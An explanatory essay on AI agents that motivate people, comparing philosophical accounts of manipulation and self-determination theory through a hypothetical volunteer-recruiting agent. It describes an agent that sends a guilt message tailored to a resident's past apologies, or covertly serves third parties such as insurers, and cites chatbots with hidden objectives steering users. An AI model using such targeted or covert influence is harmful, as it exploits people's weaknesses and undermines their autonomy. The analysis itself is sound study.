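# AI agents that shape human motivation: where cultivation ends and manipulation begins

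## What it means for an AI agent to move people to act

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments and websites. Many goals include steps that software cannot take by itself, such as carrying a parcel, opening a shop or picking up litter. To get people to take these steps, an agent can give them reasons, pay them, praise them, remind them or play on their feelings. Some of this influence leaves people with motives they can call their own, but some manipulates them or wears down their ability to decide for themselves. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which influence is acceptable, and much of their disagreement is older than AI.

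### Recruiting, directing and motivating

The OECD article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed and adapt to changing conditions. "Autonomy" here means only that the system runs without step-by-step instructions. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for groups of agents that divide a large task and work on it for long periods with little supervision.

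Recruiting means getting someone to take on a task at all. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four agents organised an in-person event in San Francisco. They belonged to the AI Village, an experiment in which AI models pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and internet access. People came, read an interactive story and voted on how the plot should branch. Agents also recruit paid workers, both through the marketplace RentAHuman and at Andon Market, a shop that an AI agent manages. People can usually ignore a recruiting message without consequence.

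Workers find it harder to refuse an agent that assigns and supervises their work. Workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of the roles AI takes on in workplaces, described managerial systems whose outputs were presumed correct. They were expected to comply, and were worse off if they didn't. They also had fewer chances to ask human managers and colleagues questions and negotiate exceptions with them, as they used to.

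Motivating people over time is more like coaching. Ride-hailing apps were doing a simple version of this years ago. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how, when drivers tried to log off, Uber reminded them of their progress toward an earnings goal, while Lyft gave out challenges, stars and badges. Influence that lasts for months can change what a person wants as well as what they do on a given day, so the kind of motive it leaves behind matters more here.

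### Motives, and whose they are

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing something because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable. Extrinsic motivation is doing something for a separate result, such as pay, praise or avoiding a penalty. Someone who cleans a riverbank because they like being by the water early in the morning has an intrinsic motive. Someone who does it for a wage has an extrinsic motive, and so does someone who finds the work tedious but cares about the river, because a clean river is also a result separate from the activity.

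An extrinsic motive can be fully a person's own. Ryan and Deci compare a student who does his homework for fear of his parents' sanctions with one who does it because she believes it is valuable for her chosen career. Neither does it for fun, but she acts with a feeling of choice, while he merely complies. Internalization, the process by which a person makes an outside reason their own, can stop halfway. People who act to avoid guilt, for example, pressure themselves but do not experience the action as fully theirs. These distinctions come from self-determination theory, which holds that lasting motivation depends on needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness.

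A person is autonomous when they govern their actions by reasons and values they understand and accept. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs and motives are not the product of manipulative or distorting influence. Agency requires that the person can act on them and has meaningful options. AI can damage either. A recommendation system that keeps offering the same narrow range of options may reduce authenticity by leading people to adapt their preferences to it. People who hand one decision after another to an AI system may lose agency because they lose the competence to make those decisions.

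Susser and colleagues count emotions and convictions as part of deliberation, and they stress that other people teach us to make independent choices in the first place. They don't expect anyone to examine every motive, because it is enough that a person could reflect on the motive and endorse it.

### Ways of influencing someone

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons they can evaluate. A dentist does this when she shows a patient the X-ray and explains why the tooth needs a filling.

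An offer is a proposal to make someone better off if they do what the proposer wants. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the example "Work for me and I will pay you". Coercion works by force or by threats, and a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes an employer who will fire anyone who does not work on Saturdays as coercive, at least in an important respect.

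"Better off" and "worse off" are relative to a point of comparison, which philosophers call a baseline, and the choice of baseline can turn an offer into a threat. Kiener recounts a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next day's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. The same difficulty arises in less extreme cases. An agent that promises next week's shifts to whoever replies within the hour may be offering a bonus or threatening a loss, depending on what the workers could already count on.

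A nudge steers people by changing how choices are presented but, as *Nudges and Nudging* (Sunstein, 2025) stresses, lets them go their own way. The usual example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. Susser and colleagues find this nudge plausibly manipulative because it is meant to work outside the customer's awareness and uses a bias, whereas a nutrition label helps the customer reflect. Defenders of nudging reply that something has to sit at eye level anyway. Robert Noggle responds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) that some bumping is inevitable on a packed subway car, but this does not excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door.

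Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. Sunstein gives the example of a seller who advertises an airline ticket at "just $199" and leaves out the fees that bring it to $299.

Manipulation is harder to define. In the ordinary, critical sense, manipulating someone means influencing them in a way that wrongs them, without using force or honestly appealing to reasons. Noggle's examples include guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgment). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Guilt trips don't fit this definition well, because the target is often fully aware of what is happening. In rival accounts, the problem is trickery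 or pressure that falls short of coercion. Plenty of influence that uses neither argument nor force still seems innocent, such as dressing up for a job interview. Sunstein prefers to define manipulation before judging it, because he thinks a manipulative act can be right, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk.

Cultivation is influence that helps a person develop motives and abilities they can understand, accept and go on using without the influencer. A good piano teacher works toward the day when the pupil can learn a new piece alone. Cultivation concerns what the person ends up with and manipulation concerns how the influence worked, so the two are not exact opposites. Noggle describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers for her and makes her better at self-reflection. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026),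 a paper on robots that adapt to their users, proposes three conditions under which influence may be acceptable: it serves the person's own goals, it is transparent, and it leaves room for informed refusal. Noggle's teacher meets at most the first condition.

### The river clean-up

People have always used these methods on one another, but an AI agent can address each person separately, learn what works on that person and run many such conversations at once. It can also serve a third party without the person knowing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may support that person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer.

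Suppose a local river trust asks an AI agent to find fifteen people every Saturday to clear litter from the riverbank. The agent has a messaging account, a modest budget and a list of residents who agreed to hear from the trust, along with their past replies. One resident on the list, Dana, came twice in the spring and has not been back. The agent can try five tactics.

1. The request. The agent tells Dana how much litter is on the bank, how long the work takes and how muddy it gets, and asks whether she will come.
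2. The wage. The agent offers Dana an hourly rate.
3. The leaderboard. The agent shows Dana her streak, a count of Saturdays in a row that drops to zero when she misses one, and ranks all the volunteers by the number of bags they have filled.
4. The guilt message. Dana's past replies are full of apologies, and the agent predicts that guilt will work on her. It writes that Ruth, who is seventy-four, cleared Dana's stretch of the bank alone last week.
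5. The handover. Dana once asked about birds, so the agent gives her the count of nests along the bank. It then teaches her to plan the rota and brief newcomers, and withdraws once she and the others can run the group.

The request is rational persuasion and the wage is an offer. The leaderboard resembles a nudge because it forbids nothing, but it also adds a small prize and a small loss. The handover is meant as cultivation.

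The guilt message is the hard case. If Ruth really did clear the stretch alone, the agent has not lied. It has not coerced Dana either, because nothing will happen to her if she stays at home. Parents use guilt in much the same way. Sunstein gives the example of a father who presses an adult child to visit by bringing up all the years he spent raising them. But the father has a grievance of his own and only one child to persuade, while the agent picked guilt because it predicted that guilt would work on Dana, and it would have picked something else for her neighbour.

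The agent could have come to use guilt without anyone at the trust asking for it. Noggle considers an algorithm that tries many variations of a message or screen and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour. It could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a human had chosen them, and philosophers disagree about whether the word still applies when no one intended the effect. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same problem for AI systems that mislead people without any identifiable human intention behind it.

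Small changes can also alter the verdict on the other tactics. A request that leaves out the sewage upstream is deceptive. A wage means something different to a person with no other income, and a handover might be a cheap way for the trust to get an unpaid manager. Attendance figures are not enough to judge any of these tactics, since all five might bring Dana to the river on Saturday. Prunkl argues more generally that observing users' behaviour is not enough to determine whether a system manipulates them. One has to find out whether they endorse their decisions after reflecting on them.

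The example is invented, but agents in the AI Village have done something similar. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes how they tried to organise volunteer clean-ups in New York and San Francisco and got thirteen sign-ups. Their formal requests for human helpers drew no replies. One volunteer said an article by the agents about why parks stay dirty had caught their attention, and another supporter cleaned a park in Philadelphia without being asked. AI Digest suggests that people engage more readily when they choose to take part than when an agent formally asks them. That may be so, but there were too few volunteers to establish it, and the account is an AI-written summary that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

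There are four main views on which tactics the agent may use. The first counts influence as manipulation if it is hidden, or if the agent doesn't care whether it gives the person good reasons. The second, from self-determination theory, depends on whether the influence meets Dana's need for autonomy or controls her. The third accepts even a deep change in her values if she can endorse it, meaning that she accepts the new motive after considering what it is and how she came to have it. The fourth relies on consent, so there is little to object to if the agent makes an open offer and Dana takes it, unless the agent or the trust has too much power over her.

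These answers depend partly on facts. If rewards weaken people's own motives, the wage and the leaderboard may drive away volunteers who would have come to the trust without them. The experience of workers already managed by software is relevant to how free Dana would be to refuse, and the record of AI agents as employers shows which tactics they use. The handover depends on whether people keep their own motives after an AI system has influenced them, or stop turning up once the messages stop.

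## The view that manipulation is hidden or careless influence

Some philosophers identify manipulation by how the influence works, regardless of whether the person gains or loses by it. If they are right, to judge the river agent we need to know how it got Dana to come, not whether she enjoyed her Saturday. It might have manipulated her by bypassing her reasoning, hiding what it was doing, leading her into a mistake, or not caring whether she saw a good reason to be there.

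### Bypassing reason

Rational persuasion works through a person's reasoning, so manipulation can be defined by contrast as influence that bypasses reasoning. The clearest case is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where a message urges viewers to drink Coke and they obey without thinking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle doubts that such advertising really works this way, and points out that a definition modelled on it would leave out most of what we call manipulation. People who give in to nagging or a guilt trip, for example, have usually thought about it, sometimes for days.

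A looser version of this view is too broad because it counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. A gruesome picture of what smoking does may give smokers no new information, and an appeal to the Golden Rule gets people to imagine themselves on the receiving end of what they plan to do. Both work partly through feeling, but few of us would call either manipulative.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a manipulator can leave the other person's reasoning intact. In one case, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and spends that time winning your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. They then have to leave the country, so they never tell the lie. You had good reason to trust them, but if you later read their diary, you could reasonably say that they had been manipulating you.

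In another case, a presidential candidate cares only about cutting greenhouse gases. She learns from polling experts which other policies are popular, adopts them and argues for them well. Even if those policies are the right ones, and people vote for her because of them, Gorin thinks she has manipulated the voters. Manipulators care only whether a reason works, so they will use good reasons when those work best.

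These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that manipulation bypasses or damages reasoning. But the liar and the candidate both hide a plan, and that secrecy may be why we call them manipulative.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They call an influence covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

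*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that suits this definition well. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent plane crashes. The crashes are real, but the stories appeal to your fear, and they would probably influence you much less if you knew why you were hearing them. Secrecy also explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people can't resist or consent to an influence they don't know about.

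Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that plenty of manipulation is open, and borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may know exactly what Mike is doing. In Klenk's own example, a marketing expert nearing thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she starts to wonder whether she should have children after all.

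Defenders of the hidden-influence account can deny that these cases are manipulation. Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when someone knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion when they know and don't assent. Neither term fits Janice's case. On the definition they cite, coercion leaves a person only one acceptable choice, but Janice could have gone to New York and put up with her parents' worrying. And Mike made her feel too guilty to go without persuading her that the trip was a bad idea.

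Klenk also objects that the secrecy test depends on what the victim notices, when it should depend on what the manipulator does. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues will think when they see her in that car, and she sees through it. By the secrecy test he has not manipulated her, although he did what he would have done to a less alert customer. Klenk worries that this makes victims responsible for preventing manipulation, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. This objection is weaker than the one from guilt trips, because a defender of the secrecy test can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. We can still blame him for trying, just as we can blame a liar who deceives no one.

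What is hidden also matters. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective that is hidden from them. This covers Gorin's candidate, whose voters hear her arguments but don't know her aim. Susser and colleagues' definition covers her less clearly, because being open to good arguments is hardly a weakness in how people decide. Neither definition covers the teenager in Noggle's article who nags a parent for a new phone and hides nothing.

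If nudges work only because people don't notice them, telling people about a nudge should weaken it. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015). They asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records the medical treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The form had an option already selected. The researchers told some participants about this default before they filled in the form and others afterwards, and gave them the chance to revise their choices. The default still influenced what people chose.

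So this default's effect did not depend on secrecy. On the hidden-influence account, the undisclosed default could still be manipulative and the disclosed one not, even if people made the same choices under both. But disclosure does look like a weak remedy. Some participants may have had no firm preference and been happy to accept the default once they knew about it. Others may have felt its pull and been unable to resist it, like the marketing expert with her advertisements. We can't tell which from the choices alone, and people might think harder about a real directive than a hypothetical one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* follows earlier experiments in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered users toward harmful decisions. It tests whether an interface that discloses manipulation during a chatbot conversation changes how far people's beliefs shift.

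### Trickery

Noggle proposed a different definition in 1996, which he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs about his wife and a jealousy she has done nothing to justify. Open guilt trips can also count, because a person can feel more guilt than the situation deserves even when they know who is causing it.

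The standards that matter are the influencer's own. Someone who frightens you away from a bridge because they believe it is about to collapse has not manipulated you, even if the bridge is sound. But by the same rule, Mike has not manipulated Janice in Barnhill's case. He thinks she *ought* to feel extremely guilty about worrying her parents, so by his own standards he is not leading her astray. Some philosophers therefore prefer objective standards, but then we need to agree on how much guilt Janice should feel.

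Pressure is a bigger problem for this account. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a man who cooks badly and tells his wife to eat his food or he will hurt himself. She need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. In a 2025 book, Noggle extends the account by arguing that manipulative pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment, which is also a kind of mistake. But the wife may correctly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than risking that he hurts himself, so she need not be acting against her better judgment.

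Klenk also doubts that manipulators are usually trying to cause mistakes. The cafeteria manager who nudges people toward salad just wants them to eat more of it. If they choose it for a poor reason, that is a side effect. Gorin makes a related point about paternalistic manipulators, who often believe that good reasons support what they are steering people toward.

### Careless influence

Klenk instead looks at how the influencer chose the method. In the 2021 paper, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons to do so. We can test this by asking whether the influencer would still have used the method if it had revealed no reasons. Gorin's candidate gave voters good arguments, but she would have switched to empty slogans if the polls had favoured them. Mike used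 guilt because it worked on Janice. The cafeteria manager doesn't show anyone why salad is a good choice.

Klenk allows that someone can reveal reasons without presenting an argument, since a picture or a display of emotion can also help a person recognise a reason and act on it. A volunteer who cries while describing a dead otter may be showing Dana why the litter matters. The influencer doesn't have to share the other person's goals either. Klenk thinks a marketer can put up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine without caring about the goals of everyone who walks past. But the poster seems to fail Klenk's own test if the marketer would have used an actor in a white coat had that sold more.

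The usual objection is that, on this account, far too much of ordinary life is manipulative. Sellers rarely aim to reveal a buyer's reasons, and parents often just want a small child to put her shoes on. Klenk accepts this, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong. It is wrong when the situation calls for persuasion, as it increasingly does as children grow older. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that calling an influence manipulative no longer implies that anyone has done wrong, and we need a further account of when people are owed reasons.

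These counterexamples have led some philosophers to give up on a single definition. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that perhaps no definition can capture manipulation. Barnhill, whom Noggle quotes, thinks that finding the feature of an influence that worries us and asking whether it is really a problem often matters more than agreeing on a definition. This may be good advice for AI, where some of the features in the definitions above are hard to find.

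### Manipulation without a human mind behind it

Iago has standards of his own and deliberately leads Othello away from them. The river agent may have come to use guilt without any such intention. Some philosophers conclude that software cannot manipulate, or can do so only in a looser sense. Others drop the requirement of intent, or attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

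There are reasons to loosen the requirement even for humans. Noggle's article discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem like a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and to be reckless about how.

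Klenk's account seems to suit AI agents best, because we can ask how a system selects its messages without deciding whether it has a mind. In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, since most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone reasons. This argument is much weaker now that language models can explain reasons for and against an action at length. But an agent that can give good reasons can still choose its messages only by how many people they get to turn up.

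Carroll and colleagues divide the problem into four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not offer a finished definition, because each axis has its own problems.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. A video recommender rewarded for engagement might steer users into a long series, which they then finish because they have already put time into it. An incentive alone is not enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. Language models can also learn to manipulate by imitating their training text.

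A system intends a behaviour, in the sense used here, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has a mind. One possible test is to change the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts. If Dana stops responding to guilt and the agent switches to flattery, that looks like planning. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for the EU's ban on manipulative techniques, uses intent to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. Without this condition, an agent that sent one guilt-inducing message while trying out options at random would count as a manipulator. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

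*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, but they can't say in general what people must be unaware of. It could be how the system was trained, how it makes decisions, or that it is operating at all. Asking users is unreliable, because they may be wrong about how the system works, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

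To judge whether a recommender causes *harm*, we have to compare its effects with what would have happened otherwise. People's preferences change anyway, and it isn't obvious whether the comparison should be with a rival product, a random feed or no feed at all. But if we leave harm out and count all intentional influence as manipulative, then a tutoring program that orders maths exercises to help students learn is manipulative too.

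The nudge to stand up, an example from Jenkins and colleagues, shows why harm alone cannot explain what makes influence manipulative. The prompt can be identical whether it serves the person's health or an insurer, and standing up may do the person just as much good in both cases. Only the purpose differs, and possibly what the person knows about it. Telling the person about the insurer would meet the hidden-influence account's objection. Klenk would still ask how the agent chose the prompt. If the agent would have given a perfectly healthy person the same prompt, it was not trying to show anyone a reason to stand.

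Jenkins and colleagues add that advertisers, platform operators and tool providers can change whom an agent serves without hacking it, through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives. A user may see nothing unusual, and the people who agreed to the contract may not think of themselves as manipulating anyone.

### Judging the river agent

The table applies the four accounts to the five clean-up tactics and gives each account's answer to whether the tactic is manipulative.

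| Tactic | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No | No | No | Depends on how the agent chose it |
| Wage | No | No, if the terms are open | No | Depends on how the agent chose it |
| Leaderboard | Only on the looser version | Borderline | Probably | Yes |
| Guilt message | Only on the looser version | Yes, if the targeting is hidden | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | Yes |
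| Handover | No | Only if the agent hides its plan | No | No, if the agent aims to show her reasons |

The guilt message is only partly open. Dana can see that the story about Ruth is meant to make her feel bad, just as Janice could see what Mike was doing. But Dana doesn't know that the agent chose guilt because of her old apologies. This makes the message a stronger case of hidden influence than anything Mike did, and it also exploits a weakness. On the trickery account, whether the message is manipulative depends on what Dana owes Ruth. Some guilt would be appropriate if Dana had promised to clear that stretch and forgotten, but if she just stayed at home on a Saturday, as volunteers are free to do, the agent is trying to make her feel guilt she doesn't deserve.

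The leaderboard hides less, because Dana can see the streak and knows that missing a week will reset it, though she may not realise how much the fear of losing it affects her. On the trickery account, the streak is manipulative if it makes her care more about an unbroken row of Saturdays than the trust itself thinks she should. On Klenk's account, it is manipulative because it doesn't show her why the river needs cleaning and the agent doesn't care that it doesn't.

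The handover looks best on every account, but the agent could still make it manipulative. If the agent sends Dana the nest count because she already cares about birds, it is helping her see why the work matters. But if it is secretly preparing her to replace a paid coordinator, it is steering her toward a goal she doesn't know about, even if she learns a lot along the way.

Klenk's account is the only one on which the plain request might count as manipulation. An agent that aims only to raise attendance may send Dana facts about litter and mud just because they happen to work on her. It would have sent her the guilt message if that had worked better, and it may be sending it to her neighbour. The request gives Dana everything she needs to decide, so it seems harsh to call this manipulation. But the trust still has a reason to change how the agent chooses its messages, because the next one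 may be less honest.

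## The view that motivation must meet the need for autonomy

Dana could know exactly how the agent chose its message and still go to the river only because she would feel terrible if she didn't. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, would object to the message for that reason alone. They judge an influence by how people experience it and what kind of motive it leaves them with. In their view, influence should support people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness rather than control them.

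Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, describe autonomy as a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions, competence as a feeling of mastery, and relatedness as a sense of belonging and connection. They call all three "needs" because they think people everywhere do worse without them, even people who say they don't value them.

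Autonomy in this theory is something a person feels. Philosophers such as Prunkl use the word for a condition that someone can lack without noticing, since a manipulated person may still feel free. Neither sense of the word means independence. In a review of research on human autonomy around robots, Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a trusted employer who shares the employees' values and can support their autonomy while making clear demands.

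### From outside pressure to personal interest

Ryan and Deci arrange motives on a continuum by how much a person experiences them as her own. Amotivation is at the bottom. Dana would be amotivated if she didn't intend to go because she saw no point in it or doubted she could manage the work.

The first real motive is *external regulation*. Dana goes because the agent pays her, or will take something away if she stays home. With *introjected regulation*, she now rewards and punishes herself, feeling proud when she goes and guilty when she doesn't.

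With *identified regulation*, Dana has come to think a clean river is worth a muddy morning, though she may still find the work dull. With *integrated regulation*, this value also fits the rest of what she cares about, such as how she votes and what she wants her children to learn. At the top of the continuum is *intrinsic motivation*, which means she goes because she likes it.

Internalization moves a motive from external toward integrated regulation. The theorists call external and introjected motives *controlled* and the other three *autonomous*. So guilt counts as a controlled motive even when it comes from Dana's own mind.

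Most people act from several of these motives at once, so researchers ask them how far they agree with various reasons for doing something. The Center for Self-Determination Theory (2022) describes three ways of scoring the answers. Researchers can keep a separate score for each kind of motive, average them into one autonomous and one controlled score, or combine them all into a single number called the relative autonomy index. One common form is:

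relative autonomy index = (2 × intrinsic) + identified − introjected − (2 × external)

Suppose two of the river volunteers, Ruth and Tom, rate each kind of reason from 1 to 7. Ruth loves being by the water and scores 6 for intrinsic, 5 for identified, 2 for introjected and 1 for external motivation. Her index is 12 + 5 − 2 − 2 = 13. Tom goes mainly because his employer counts volunteering in his appraisal and because he would feel bad about letting people down. His scores, in the same order, are 2, 3, 6 and 6, so his index is 4 + 3 − 6 − 12 = −11. The index can range from −18 to 18. Ruth and Tom may attend equally often, but we would expect Tom to stop coming if his employer stopped counting volunteering.

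### Rewards as information and as control

The same reward can support one person's motivation and undermine another's, depending on what it means to each of them. Ryan and Deci call this meaning the reward's *functional significance*. Feedback is informational when it shows people what they do well or how to improve, and this tends to strengthen intrinsic motivation and internalization. It is controlling when people experience it as pressure toward a particular behaviour or result.

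Suppose the trust sends Dana an unexpected café voucher after a hard Saturday, with a note saying that her stretch of the bank is the cleanest it has been in years. She will probably take it as a sign that she did well. If the agent promises the same voucher for four Saturdays in a row, she may start going for the voucher.

School grades are the theorists' favourite example of ineffective feedback. Ryan and Deci argue that a grade by itself mostly shows students how they compare with others and does little to help them improve. In an experiment by Grolnick and Ryan, grading was associated with lower intrinsic motivation and weaker conceptual learning.

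The distinction between controlling and informational rewards can become circular, because we can always call a reward controlling if it weakens someone's motivation and informational if it strengthens it. To avoid this, researchers have to measure how people understood the reward separately from its effect on them. Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues point out in *Self-determination theory in the workplace* (2026) that the meta-analyses of reward experiments have not examined this understanding, which the theory calls functional significance. The distinction is plausible, but the theory relies on it more heavily than the tests so far justify.

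### What supportive managers and teachers do

Slemp, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Leader autonomy support in the workplace*, describe managers who take an interest in how their employees see things, give them choices and a say, and encourage them to take initiative. These managers avoid using rewards or sanctions to motivate people. When they need something done, they explain why and acknowledge that an employee may not feel like doing it.

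Reeve and Jang watched teachers at work and compared what they did with the motivation their students reported. Students were more autonomously motivated when teachers listened, left time for independent work and gave hints to those who were stuck. They were less so when teachers gave away the answers or kept saying "should" and "have to".

Gagné and colleagues describe an experiment by Legault and others with brochures meant to reduce prejudice. People who read a brochure in autonomy-supportive language were afterwards less prejudiced than a control group, while those who read one in controlling language were more prejudiced. An agent that writes to hundreds of residents could repeat the mistake of using controlling language many times.

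Ryan and Deci note that people may not feel autonomous when they choose between options they don't want, or when the choice has a subtle pressure built in. For example, the agent might ask Dana whether she would rather start at eight or nine without asking whether she wants to come. Someone with only one option can still feel autonomous if she accepts its value.

Supporting autonomy doesn't mean leaving people alone either. The theorists distinguish control from *structure*, which means clear expectations, consistent rules and useful feedback. Aelterman and others mapped the teaching styles of Belgian secondary teachers, with "domineering" at one extreme and "abandoning" at another.

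### Evidence from workplaces and classrooms

Slemp and colleagues combined 72 studies with 32,870 participants. Most of the studies were surveys in which workers rated how much their manager supported their autonomy, as well as their own motivation and well-being. The table gives some of the correlations, corrected for measurement error. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

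| What the studies measured | Correlation with the manager's autonomy support |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction of the need for autonomy | 0.57 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.56 |
| Well-being | 0.46 |
| Autonomous motivation | 0.38 |
| Controlled motivation | 0.00 |
| Performance, rated by the worker | 0.35 |
| Performance, measured in other ways | 0.15 |
| Intention to quit | −0.40 |

The zero for controlled motivation means that workers with supportive managers were just as likely as others to work for the money or out of guilt, but they tended to have better reasons as well. This is consistent with good management adding to people's motives without removing the old ones.

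The other figures in the table may be inflated, because nearly all the other measures in these studies were self-reports. The manager's style accounted for about 12% of the variation in performance when workers rated themselves, but about 2% when colleagues, supervisors or objective records supplied the measure. Someone who is generally happy at work may give high marks to the boss, the job and themselves.

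Most of the studies also collected data at a single point in time, so they can't show what caused what. Managers may simply give more freedom to people who are already motivated. Adding more studies of the same kind does not solve this. *Need Support and Need Thwarting* (Howard, Slemp and Wang, 2024) combined 8,693 correlations from 388,912 students. *Self‐Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes* (Hagger and McAnally Star, 2026) covered 192 workplace studies, all correlational, and 157 measured everything on one occasion.

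Experiments provide better evidence. In a small study, Hardré and Reeve trained managers to support their employees' autonomy and compared them with untrained managers. Slemp and colleagues report that five weeks later, the trained managers were more supportive, and their employees were more autonomously motivated and more engaged in their work. Reeve and others ran a similar experiment with teachers and sent observers into their classrooms three times. The trained teachers were more supportive than the control group, and their students were more engaged.

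Su and Reeve pooled 19 studies of this kind of training and found an effect of 0.63. If the effect is in standard deviations and scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a trained group did better than about 74% of the untrained group.

Ryan and Deci defend self-reports by arguing that we can't find out what a reward or an instruction means to people without asking them. They also want researchers to check the answers against behaviour and biology. In one such study, Reeve and Tseng exposed students to a controlling, a neutral or an autonomy-supportive teacher and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva. Cortisol was highest with the controlling teacher and lowest with the supportive one.

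Together, the experiments make it unlikely that the whole pattern arises because cheerful people give more positive answers on questionnaires. But they are about human managers and teachers. Glawe and colleagues found only 22 empirical studies of people's autonomy or sense of agency around robots, and call for longer studies outside the laboratory.

### The trouble with a single number

The relative autonomy index assumes that the kinds of motivation lie along one line. Chemolli and Gagné (2014), in *Evidence against the continuum structure underlying motivation measures derived from self-determination theory*, argued that the questionnaires don't support this. Gagné later co-wrote the study that defenders of the continuum cite in reply, *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation* (Howard, Gagné and Bureau). According to Bureau and Guay's (2023) summary of that study, the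 correlations between the motives put them in the order self-determination theory predicts.

Even if the order is right, it doesn't justify adding up the scores. The formula gives an external motive exactly twice the weight of an introjected one, and nothing in the order supports that number. The formula also gives a score of 0 both to a volunteer who rates every kind of reason 7 and to one who rates every kind 1, although the first has many strong motives and the second has hardly any.

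The sign of the index can also be misleading. Manitoba Education says in an exercise questionnaire that a positive score means motivation is primarily intrinsic, but someone who rates identified reasons 7 and all other reasons 1 scores 2 + 7 − 1 − 2 = 6. This person exercises because they think it matters and finds it no fun at all.

Gagné and colleagues report that the separate scores predict outcomes better than the combined index does. They also note that identified motivation explains job performance better than intrinsic motivation does, though the index gives identified motivation half as much weight. These are good reasons not to let an agent use the index as a target. They don't count against the theory itself, because the Center's other two scoring methods show that the theory doesn't need the index.

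### Whether everyone needs autonomy

Some psychologists think the theory mistakes a Western ideal for a human need. Markus, Kitayama and Heiman argued that autonomy is not important in traditionalist or collectivist cultures. The best-known evidence for a cultural difference comes from Iyengar and Lepper's 1999 experiments with American children. European American children were most motivated to solve word puzzles they had picked themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mothers had picked the puzzles for them.

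The theorists can answer that this finding concerns choice, which they distinguish from autonomy. A child who trusts her mother may take up the puzzle willingly, and by their definition that is enough for autonomy. Ryan and Deci agree that cultures differ in how much they value autonomy, but maintain that people everywhere benefit from it. They cite a meta-analysis by Yu and others that found no difference between East Asian and North American samples in how much autonomy matters for well-being.

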